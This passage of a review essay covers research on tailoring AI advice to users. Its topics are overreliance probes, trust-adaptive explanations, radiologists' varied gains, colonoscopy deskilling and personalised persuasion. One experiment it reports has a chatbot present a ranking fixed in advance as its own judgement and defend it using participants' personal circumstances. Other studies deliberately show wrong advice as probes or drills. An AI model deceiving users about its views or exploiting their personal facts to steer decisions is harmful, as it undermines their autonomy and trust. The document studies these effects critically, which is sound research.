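In pilot sessions, many people said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. The researchers therefore split participants at the median into "overreliers" and the rest. People's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the next ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first. This suggested that the two groups might need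 different support.

Overreliance was less stable when the situation changed. In another experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts, with a timer in every other shift. People's behaviour in their first shift predicted whether they would overrely later only if that shift had a timer. Overreliance may therefore depend more on the task, and perhaps the day, than on the person.

### Sorting people with probe questions

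In ordinary use, a system does not know which of its recommendations are wrong, so it cannot directly measure overreliance. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) measured it with probe questions, for which the designers knew the right answer and deliberately showed wrong advice.

In the first test of the probes, 147 people treated aliens for 20 minutes under time pressure. In the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third. Each person got only one kind of probe, either easy or hard, with the advice shown either before or after they gave a first answer.

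The researchers expected easy probes to distinguish overreliers from other people better than hard ones, because almost anybody may accept wrong advice on a hard puzzle. Suppose overreliers accept wrong advice 80% of the time on any puzzle, while others accept it 10% of the time on easy puzzles and 60% on hard ones. If the groups are the same size, somebody who accepts wrong advice on two easy probes is 64 times as likely to be an overrelier as not, compared with less than twice as likely for two hard probes. The researchers also expected probes to work better when the advice came first, because people who have already worked out an answer have a reason to reject bad advice even if they usually overrely.

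Easy probes did work better (p = 0.015 after two probes). The timing of the advice made no significant difference (p = 0.45), although probes that showed the advice after a first answer did slightly better. After two probes, or about six minutes, the method classified 92% of people correctly. Adding response times, overall reliance and personality scores did not improve accuracy.

The 92% probably overstates how well the two probes predict later behaviour. The researchers grouped people by their overreliance on all questions in the first ten minutes, which would include the probes. At the pace people worked, the probes made up nearly a third of those questions.

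Questionnaires were less useful. In this experiment, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness. In the next, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less open-minded in their thinking. In both experiments, overreliers reported making less effort and feeling that they had less choice.

### Whether the two groups needed different support

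The second experiment had 526 participants. Everyone received random support until they had answered two easy probes, then support under one of four policies. The policy for overreliers showed advice before they answered when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. The policy for the others always showed advice, but asked them to answer before seeing it only on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. The table gives people's scores relative to the AI's, in percentage points.

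| Policy after the probes | Overreliers, score | Others, score | Overreliers, seconds per alien | Others, seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own group's policy | +3 | +5 | 32.5 | 50.6 |
| The other group's policy | −3 | +8 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| Advice always first | −3 | +9 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
| Random support | −10 | +9 | 39.1 | 48.6 |

Overreliers scored six points higher with their own policy than when advice always came first (p = 0.006), and 13 points higher than with random support. The other participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between policies, but they were slower with their own policy than with the overreliers' policy or with advice that always came first. Across all participants, personalising did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.11).

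This experiment also gave people the policy meant for the other group, which most tailoring studies don't do. The results do not favour tailoring. Overreliers scored +3 with either policy, while the others scored +8 with the overreliers' policy and +5 with their own. Giving everyone the overreliers' policy would have worked at least as well without any probes, and would have saved the others about 11 seconds per alien. The others also rated the AI as most helpful under that policy.

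As in the exercise study, the software had data on which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The policy for overreliers therefore hid all of the wrong ones and no others, which would benefit almost anybody.

A user's overreliance could matter more when the AI's uncertainty estimates are realistically imperfect, because hiding bad advice then also hides some good advice. Suppose two users are each right 50% of the time alone and 85% of the time with correct advice, but wrong advice cuts one user's accuracy to 10% and the other's to 40%. By the threshold formula for hiding advice, the software should hide advice from the first user when the advice has less than a 53% chance of being right, and from the second only when that chance is below 22%. An experiment with an AI whose confidence is imperfect could test whether this difference is large enough to justify probing users for overreliance.

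### Habits from earlier support

Swaroop and colleagues had not expected their policy to slow the more careful participants, so they examined how this group used the advice. In the first experiment, after ten minutes of random support, careful participants accepted 58% of second-best recommendations but only 22% of wrong ones. They seem to have checked whether the suggested medicine worked and, if it did, stopped looking for a better one.

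In the second experiment, the policy changed after about six minutes. Careful participants who continued with random support accepted 18% of wrong recommendations, but those who switched to their own group's policy accepted 41%. Some of those who switched checked the advice, some ignored it and some simply followed it. The researchers suspect that six minutes of varied support was not long enough for everyone to learn to check. Careful people who got the overreliers' policy never saw wrong advice after the probes, so they could safely accept whatever appeared, and they became faster. A habit of accepting everything could be dangerous if a real system occasionally showed a wrong recommendation.

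The evidence for learned habits is suggestive at best. Random support often showed advice after people had given a first answer, whereas the careful group's policy always showed wrong advice before they answered, and this difference alone may explain why people accepted more of it. The first experiment also sorted people by ten minutes of behaviour instead of two probes, so its careful group may have included fewer people who overrelied. The earlier time-pressure study provides better evidence for lasting habits, because people who had worked against a timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared.

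If support does shape habits, a system needs to keep reassessing each user and adjusting her support, because that support may change the behaviour the system used to classify her.

### Adapting to how much people trust the AI

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer school science questions with two options and doctors diagnose invented patients by choosing among four conditions. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. A group of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors used each version of the support.

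In a preliminary study, researchers analysed cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures pool different doctors, so they don't show how much an individual doctor's behaviour changes with their trust.

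The main experiments added a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. A language model wrote both. For a boy with a hoarse voice, for example, the supporting explanation was that hoarseness is typical of laryngitis. The counter-explanation was that laryngitis was still the likely diagnosis, but the pain in his tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

| | Supporting explanation when trust was low | Counter-explanation when trust was high |
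|---|---|---|
| Main error it targeted | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover doctors, laypeople with an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy, and laypeople with an overconfident AI. Total inappropriate reliance is the share of correct advice people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted, so it can exceed 100%. The table covers only disagreements at moments of low or high trust. The improvements were smaller across all disagreements.

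Using both kinds of explanation in one session worked better than using either alone. In a test where a small language model assisted with science questions, the combination raised accuracy when trust was low or high from 58.4% to 67.8%. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a message falsely saying that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra reasoning, did not help.

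These experiments provide stronger evidence for adaptive support than the alien study because they also tested showing each type of explanation every time. Showing supporting explanations with every case did not bring similar gains and made doctors less accurate. Counter-explanations also helped less when people saw them every time.

But these comparisons do not show that trust was the right signal. People who see explanations only occasionally may pay more attention to them regardless of trust, much as Noti and Chen's participants accepted more advice when it appeared at random. A fair control group would see the same number of explanations at random moments. Comparing only moments of low or high trust is also a problem because the explanations could change people's trust, so the low-trust moments in two versions of the experiment might come from different kinds of people. Few people had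 enough such moments for the researchers to compare individuals reliably.

Low trust can also be justified. The overconfident AI was right 64% of the time, while laypeople scored 67% on such questions without help. Yet the system gave distrustful users a convincing argument for its answer even when that answer was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should consider whether users' trust matches the AI's trustworthiness.

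Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to adapt to the user's trust. It estimates that trust, mostly from whether the user accepts its answers, and compares it with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. If the gap is too wide, the chatbot shows a warning and changes the instructions to the language model. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, the researchers found several faults in their design. For instance, the system's rules called for explanations when users trusted it too much, but correcting the answer narrowed the gap in all six cases where it was tried. The estimate of trustworthiness also depended on a human observer judging each step, so the system could not yet run by itself.

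### Detecting trust without asking

Asking for a rating after every decision interrupts people's work, and a doctor would have to answer dozens of times a day. Okamura and Yamada considered such questions too intrusive for practical use. However, the ratings do not seem to distort decisions much. In Srinivasan and Thomason's comparison, people who gave ratings had 62% accuracy and 35% overreliance, compared with 60% and 37% for people who did not.

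The researchers also tried to infer trust from the record of each session, including how often the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. They tuned their methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. The best estimate correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings. No method scored above 0.5 on F1 for detecting moments of low or high trust. An F1 score reaches 1 only when a method catches every such moment and raises no false alarms. A system that relied on these estimates would often give people the wrong kind of explanation.

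More detailed records of behaviour may work better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how many ended up in people's work. People who overrelied tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway. People who overrelied less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

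These patterns could let software detect overreliance as it happens, without questions or probes. So far they are only correlations, and nobody in the study received different support because of them. Copying a whole answer is sensible when the answer is right, so a detector trained on sessions with many planted errors might raise many false alarms in ordinary use.

### Rehearsals and reliance drills

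Probes avoid these problems of inference but require the system to mislead its users. This is harmless when the patients are fictional aliens, but a doctor who accepts a false recommendation could hurt a real patient, and a doctor who discovers the practice may stop trusting good advice. Using invented patients would protect real ones, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors would know the patients were fake and might behave differently.

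Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose managing the risk of overreliance with drills in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI's output and checks whether staff notice. The researchers compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. Investigators would choose a mistake that staff should be able to catch, assess the danger, run the drill, check for harm and then help anybody who failed, starting with a simple warning.

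Drills are more realistic during normal work but safer in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues suggest inserting a small medical error into about one in a thousand of the emails to patients that doctors draft with AI. The system would block the email if the doctor tried to send it, and doctors could suspend drills for urgent messages. In settings such as nuclear command, the researchers would allow drills only in training, because a misleading system would always be too dangerous in live use.

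Drills could also make staff anxious, or lead them to reject too much good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain that the AI is useful as well as fallible. They also outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills reduce overreliance without lowering overall performance, but report no results.

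Even if drills work as training, they may be too rare to guide adaptive support. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would see one drill about every 20 working days, so two drills would take about two months. By then, her workload, her habits and the AI itself may have changed. Rehearsal sessions could collect the same evidence in minutes, using real mistakes the AI has made. But doctors who know they are in a rehearsal will probably check the advice more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon.

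## Studies of clinicians and other professionals

Most experiments so far have tested online workers and students, who usually know less about their cases than professionals do. Professionals' employers also already know who is a trainee and who is a specialist, so hospitals could tailor support with little extra effort if experience or training predicts who benefits from AI advice or explanations.

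### Which radiologists gained from AI advice

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. The radiologists estimated from chest X-rays the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture. They did this with and without the AI's probabilities. Error was the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference answer, and benefit was the number of points by which the AI reduced that error.

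On average, the AI made almost no difference, reducing error by less than a tenth of a point. But the half of the radiologists who responded better to it improved by 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36, after a correction for measurement noise. These changes are modest, since errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Responses varied more on whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, where individual changes ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

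Years of experience, a subspecialty in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain, either separately or together. When a model combining all three was used to split the radiologists by predicted gain, the group with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points and the group with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09. Each average was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a characteristic that accounted for a third of the gap between good and poor responders. Still, a hospital could not have used what it knew about these radiologists' careers to predict reliably who would gain more.

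The size of the AI's error was a better predictor of how its advice affected radiologists' accuracy. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists improved by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 16.8. This is partly arithmetic, because anyone who moves towards a badly wrong estimate becomes less accurate. The pattern was also reversed for two of the 15 findings. Still, the results suggest that a hospital might gain more from a better AI, or from reliable warnings about doubtful predictions, than from choosing which radiologists should see the advice.

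Yu and colleagues still favour tailoring AI assistance to the individual. They found no reliable way to predict how a radiologist would respond to the AI, so they propose testing each one with it on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. Because their AI gave probabilities without reasons, the study does not show whether different radiologists need different explanations.

### How chance can make weak readers seem to gain most

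When Yu and colleagues calculated radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI help using the same cases, each extra point of unaided error went with 0.36 points more benefit. But regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, can produce this pattern even when the AI has no effect.

Suppose all radiologists are equally skilled and the AI has no effect on them. Each has a true average error of 10 points, but by chance their measured error is 8 or 12 on any particular set of cases. Researchers measure everyone without AI on set 1 and with AI on set 2, and call those with an error of 12 on set 1 "weak" and those with an error of 8 "strong".

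| Average error | "Weak" group | "Strong" group |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1, without AI | 12 | 8 |
| Set 2, with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent benefit (set 1 minus set 2) | +2 | −2 |
| Set 3, without AI | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit on new cases (set 3 minus set 2) | 0 | 0 |

The "weak" group had bad luck on set 1 and average luck on set 2, so its members seem to gain two points from a useless AI. Their bad luck on set 1 both puts them in the weak group and skews the baseline for calculating their benefit. Researchers can avoid this by using set 1 only to rank people and measuring the benefit on other cases, as in the last two rows.

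When Yu and colleagues split the cases in this way, the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant. Weaker radiologists may still gain a little more, because the estimate leaned slightly in that direction and was significant for three of the 15 findings before a correction for multiple tests. Radiologists who were better without AI also tended to perform better with it, but a designer can't use that to decide who should get which support.

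### Experience, training and job title

Reviews of other imaging tasks report that less experienced readers gain more from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) found that AI generally helped trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians more than experienced radiologists, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of lung nodules in which AI raised detection from 64% to 77% among residents but hardly changed it among senior radiologists.

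Regression to the mean affects comparisons that rank readers by their unaided scores and then use the same scores to calculate the benefit. It does not explain these results if the researchers grouped readers by training or years of experience, because chance errors on the unaided cases do not change which group a reader is in.

Small reader groups and inconsistent definitions of seniority also weaken the evidence. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which doctors read scans with and without AI, and found a median of only 5.5 readers per study. A "junior" group may therefore consist of two or three people. Singh and colleagues note that one study counted a reader with five years of experience as junior, while others set the threshold for senior at five years.

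Many of the reported gains are in sensitivity, the share of real fractures or nodules that a reader finds. A reader who accepts more of the AI's marks will find more nodules but may also raise more false alarms. In Singh's review, false alarms increased with AI in four of the five studies that reported them.

Similar evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, grouped 13 Norwegian endoscopists by how many colonoscopies they had performed. The seven less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% while using it. The six experienced ones did not improve (28.3% and 26.7%). Practice may account for some of the difference, because the less experienced group's examinations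 with AI took place about 11 months after its first ones.

These results are compatible with Yu's. All of Yu's participants were radiologists, while the fracture studies included emergency doctors and other non-specialists, so their participants' training varied much more. Training may therefore matter even if years of experience within a specialty do not. But unless experts do better without the AI, a hospital can give it to everybody.

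For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human radiologist. In about half of the cases, arrows on the image pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

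The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.04) and by 3.4 among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The paper concludes that the non-experts benefited, but it does not test whether they benefited more than the experts. Judging from the two p-values, if the arrows helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about half the time. The radiologists were right so often that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows seem to have helped them considerably too. There was no crossover, since neither group did worse with the arrows.

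All the diagnoses were correct, and the researchers counted a doctor as accurate if she agreed with the diagnosis. The arrows could have produced the same result just by making doctors more likely to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice.

Specialists sometimes gain as much as other doctors. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' cancer would come under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Sensitivity rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. The doctors always saw the prediction and explanation together, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

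Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant praising specific effort instead of just saying "good job". The AI was right 80% of the time. The figures with AI in the table are averages over four versions of its advice, three of which included explanations. The last row is calculated from the other figures.

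| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 80% |
| Correct advice rejected | 18% | 11% |

The tutors followed less of the bad advice than the online participants did, but also less of the good advice. Because most of the advice was good, this extra caution gained them about two correct answers per hundred but lost them about six. Giving written reasons for the advice made people follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

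This study is probably not about expertise. The tutors were no better at the task without AI than the online participants, who had just completed the same short training. They were also 17 years younger on average. Tutors may reject advice because they are confident in their own judgement, even when that confidence is unjustified. A system that used job titles to identify experts would have misjudged both groups, while a short test would have shown that they were about equally skilled.

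### Explanations for sonographers

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of a model's explanation from that of its prediction. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the model's training data.

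The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The further improvement with the explanation was not statistically significant, and its effect varied widely between clinicians. Six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so relying on it more would have helped the clinicians on average. The theory predicts this when an AI is much more accurate than its users. The clinicians agreed with the model's estimate 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them.

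Changes in agreement may account for some of the individual results. One participant's agreement with the estimates rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the estimates. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. When a model is this much better than its users, an explanation can reduce errors just by persuading people to agree with it. But a third participant's error also fell by 7.1 days, although they agreed only slightly more often than before, so agreement doesn't explain all of the results.

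Nothing the researchers knew about participants before the final stage, including their age, clinical experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. The only significant predictors were participants' answers to questions about the explanations afterwards. Those who found the explanations helpful had generally improved (the correlation between helpfulness rating and change in error was −0.74). Clinicians could perhaps try out explanations and then decide whether to keep them, but this would be risky as a general policy because participants in several earlier experiments preferred the support that helped them less.

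With only ten participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach significance, so the study could have missed even a strong predictor. The individual results are also compatible with anything from an average improvement of about four and a half days to an average worsening of nearly two. No comparison group repeated the second stage without explanations, so practice or chance may have caused some of the changes. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and nobody had trained them to judge age by eye.

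Nicolson and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Yu's group. They suggest that people may have responded so differently because the explanations did not match how clinicians reason. Sonographers think in terms of measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". The researchers would first look for a format that works more consistently for everyone, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines or training people to use them. They still consider personalisation worth studying. That order is sensible because a confusing explanation needs fixing whoever reads it, but their experiment did not test a better format.

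### When clinicians want explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Six said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient's condition or the decision is. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it helps to tell pneumonia from another lung disease. The researchers concluded that explanations matter most for establishing trust at first, and matter less as clinicians get to know a system.

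Two participants thought the need for explanations also depends on experience. A senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". This fits the expertise reversal effect, but half of the participants were senior and only three were junior, so it is partly a view of what other people need.

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. The clinicians did not mind much as long as the alert was accurate, which it always was in these cases. On a real ward, they would not yet know whether an alert was accurate, and a doubtful reason might be their only warning of a false alarm.

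In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 HIV care providers, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure. They wanted explanations that would help them decide what to do next, and they considered patients' social circumstances central to their own assessments of risk. Their trust was conditional and developed over time. The prototype showed three illustrative patients with preset risk levels, so participants could not learn from experience whether the predictions deserved trust.

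These interviews give designers a reason to vary explanations with the difficulty of the case and the user's familiarity with the system. But neither study measured whether such explanations improve decisions.

### Unaided skill after routine AI use

Professionals who use AI every day may lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

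Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The drop was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison centres without AI, which could have revealed seasonal or other trends. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Workload is another possible explanation, because busier endoscopists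 may look less carefully. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the period after, including those done with AI. The endoscopists also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Someone used to watching for the AI's marks might search less thoroughly on days without them. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that clinicians who use a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed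 the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues did not find a lasting loss. The experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists, because those with the lowest rates did few of the final examinations. They had therefore improved temporarily with AI but had not learned to find more polyps without it.

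The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. Their experienced endoscopists had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

The Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out harm. For the experienced group, it is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The study also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would have missed a decline in detecting smaller ones.

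Neither study tested explanations, and nobody has shown that a different kind of support would prevent such a loss, though Budzyń and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing might. Regular sessions without AI would at least let hospitals measure each clinician's current skill.

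## Experiments on personalised advice as persuasion, and the ethics of profiling users

The experiments described so far were mostly designed to help people decide well. Other researchers study persuasion, which is how far a message moves people towards a position someone else has chosen. They test whether messages are more persuasive when they draw on facts about the recipient. Their findings matter for decision support because a system can use the same facts to correct or increase a person's reliance on its advice.

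### Arguing for a ranking chosen in advance

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares before to rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw market data and arguments for and against investing in each company. No company was an obvious winner, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

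Each participant then discussed the companies with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4. The researchers had assigned it one of the six rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement. In every conversation, it announced its ranking, defended its top choice, and then compared the companies in pairs. It could use only the facts on the screen, had to remind participants that the decision was theirs, and could not ask them to change their rankings. After sending at least five messages, participants ranked the companies again.

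For half the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their personality, so a very extraverted person might get exclamation marks and emojis. For another half, chosen independently of the first so that the two overlapped, it tied every argument to their values and circumstances, such as their job, age, income or household. The table shows how many people changed their ranking, calculated from the published totals.

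| | Circumstances not used | Circumstances used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Style matched to personality | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Both styles together | 35.0% | 59.2% |

Using people's circumstances had a clear effect. Matching their style raised the overall share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes.

Most of the changes brought people closer to the chatbot's ranking. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company must move, which gives 0, 2 or 4. Somebody who starts with B, A, C and adopts the chatbot's A, B, C has moved two points towards it. The average movement was 1.48 points when the chatbot used people's circumstances and 0.98 when it did not. Using circumstances roughly doubled the odds of greater movement (odds ratio 2.04, plausible range 1.23 to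 3.38). Matching style made no difference on this measure.

People noticed the tailoring and said the chatbot had influenced them more (5.20 against 4.46 out of seven). But seven other ratings, including trust, likeability and whether its ranking was right, did not detectably change. A company that monitored only those seven ratings would have missed the effect on decisions.

Participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company do not fit this pattern. The gap between their ratings of the chatbot's first and last choices shifted towards the chatbot's view by about 27 points whether or not it used their circumstances. If tailoring had made the chatbot's first choice look better, the shift should have been larger in the tailored version. The comparison is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the finding needs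 repeating, preferably with real money at stake.

Personal facts made the tailored chatbot's argument more effective without making its ranking any more suitable for the participant. Age and income should affect how people invest, so tailoring could have made the chatbot a better adviser, but the researchers had fixed its ranking before giving it any information about the participant. It would have used the same person's age to argue for whichever of the six rankings it had drawn.

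Participants who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors felt more influenced than advanced investors and experts did. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), though this difference was not significant after correction. Less experienced investors may therefore be easier for a chatbot to persuade in general, but the analysis was exploratory, and the effect of tailoring advice to people's circumstances did not reliably differ between the two groups.

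### Mixed results for targeted messages

Early experiments with language models seemed to confirm that targeted messages are more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned of a "manipulation machine" that could target individuals' vulnerabilities without human input.

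Several larger tests on political opinions have found little or no benefit from targeting. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader, and its targeted messages persuaded people no better than its untargeted ones. They noted in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that targeting might still help with better models or prompts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two studies with more than 1,800 people each. All the messages shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, and targeting had no clear additional effect.

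*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate, from three experiments with 76,977 participants. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive, and made its claims less accurate. Designers worried about undue influence should therefore examine how a system argues with all users before they examine how it personalises.

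*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in short online debates. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. But the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which isolates the effect of tailoring, was only just significant (p = 0.04), with 150 debates of each kind.

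One experiment came close to contradicting the stock study. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. A chatbot, also based on GPT-5.4, then argued against the experts. When it explained its points through analogies to a participant's work or hobbies, it lowered people's confidence in the experts less than the plain version did. Combining the analogies with a warm tone closed most of this gap. Tailoring did not detectably change decisions. With every version of the chatbot, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

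The two studies' results may differ because the personal facts seemed relevant to the decision in only one of them. An analogy to somebody's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that it may have diluted the argument. Income and age, by contrast, seem relevant to an investment even when the adviser uses them to defend a random ranking. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the relevance of the facts.

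Personalising a message with a mistaken profile can make it less effective than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly targeted appeals beat generic ones in only one.

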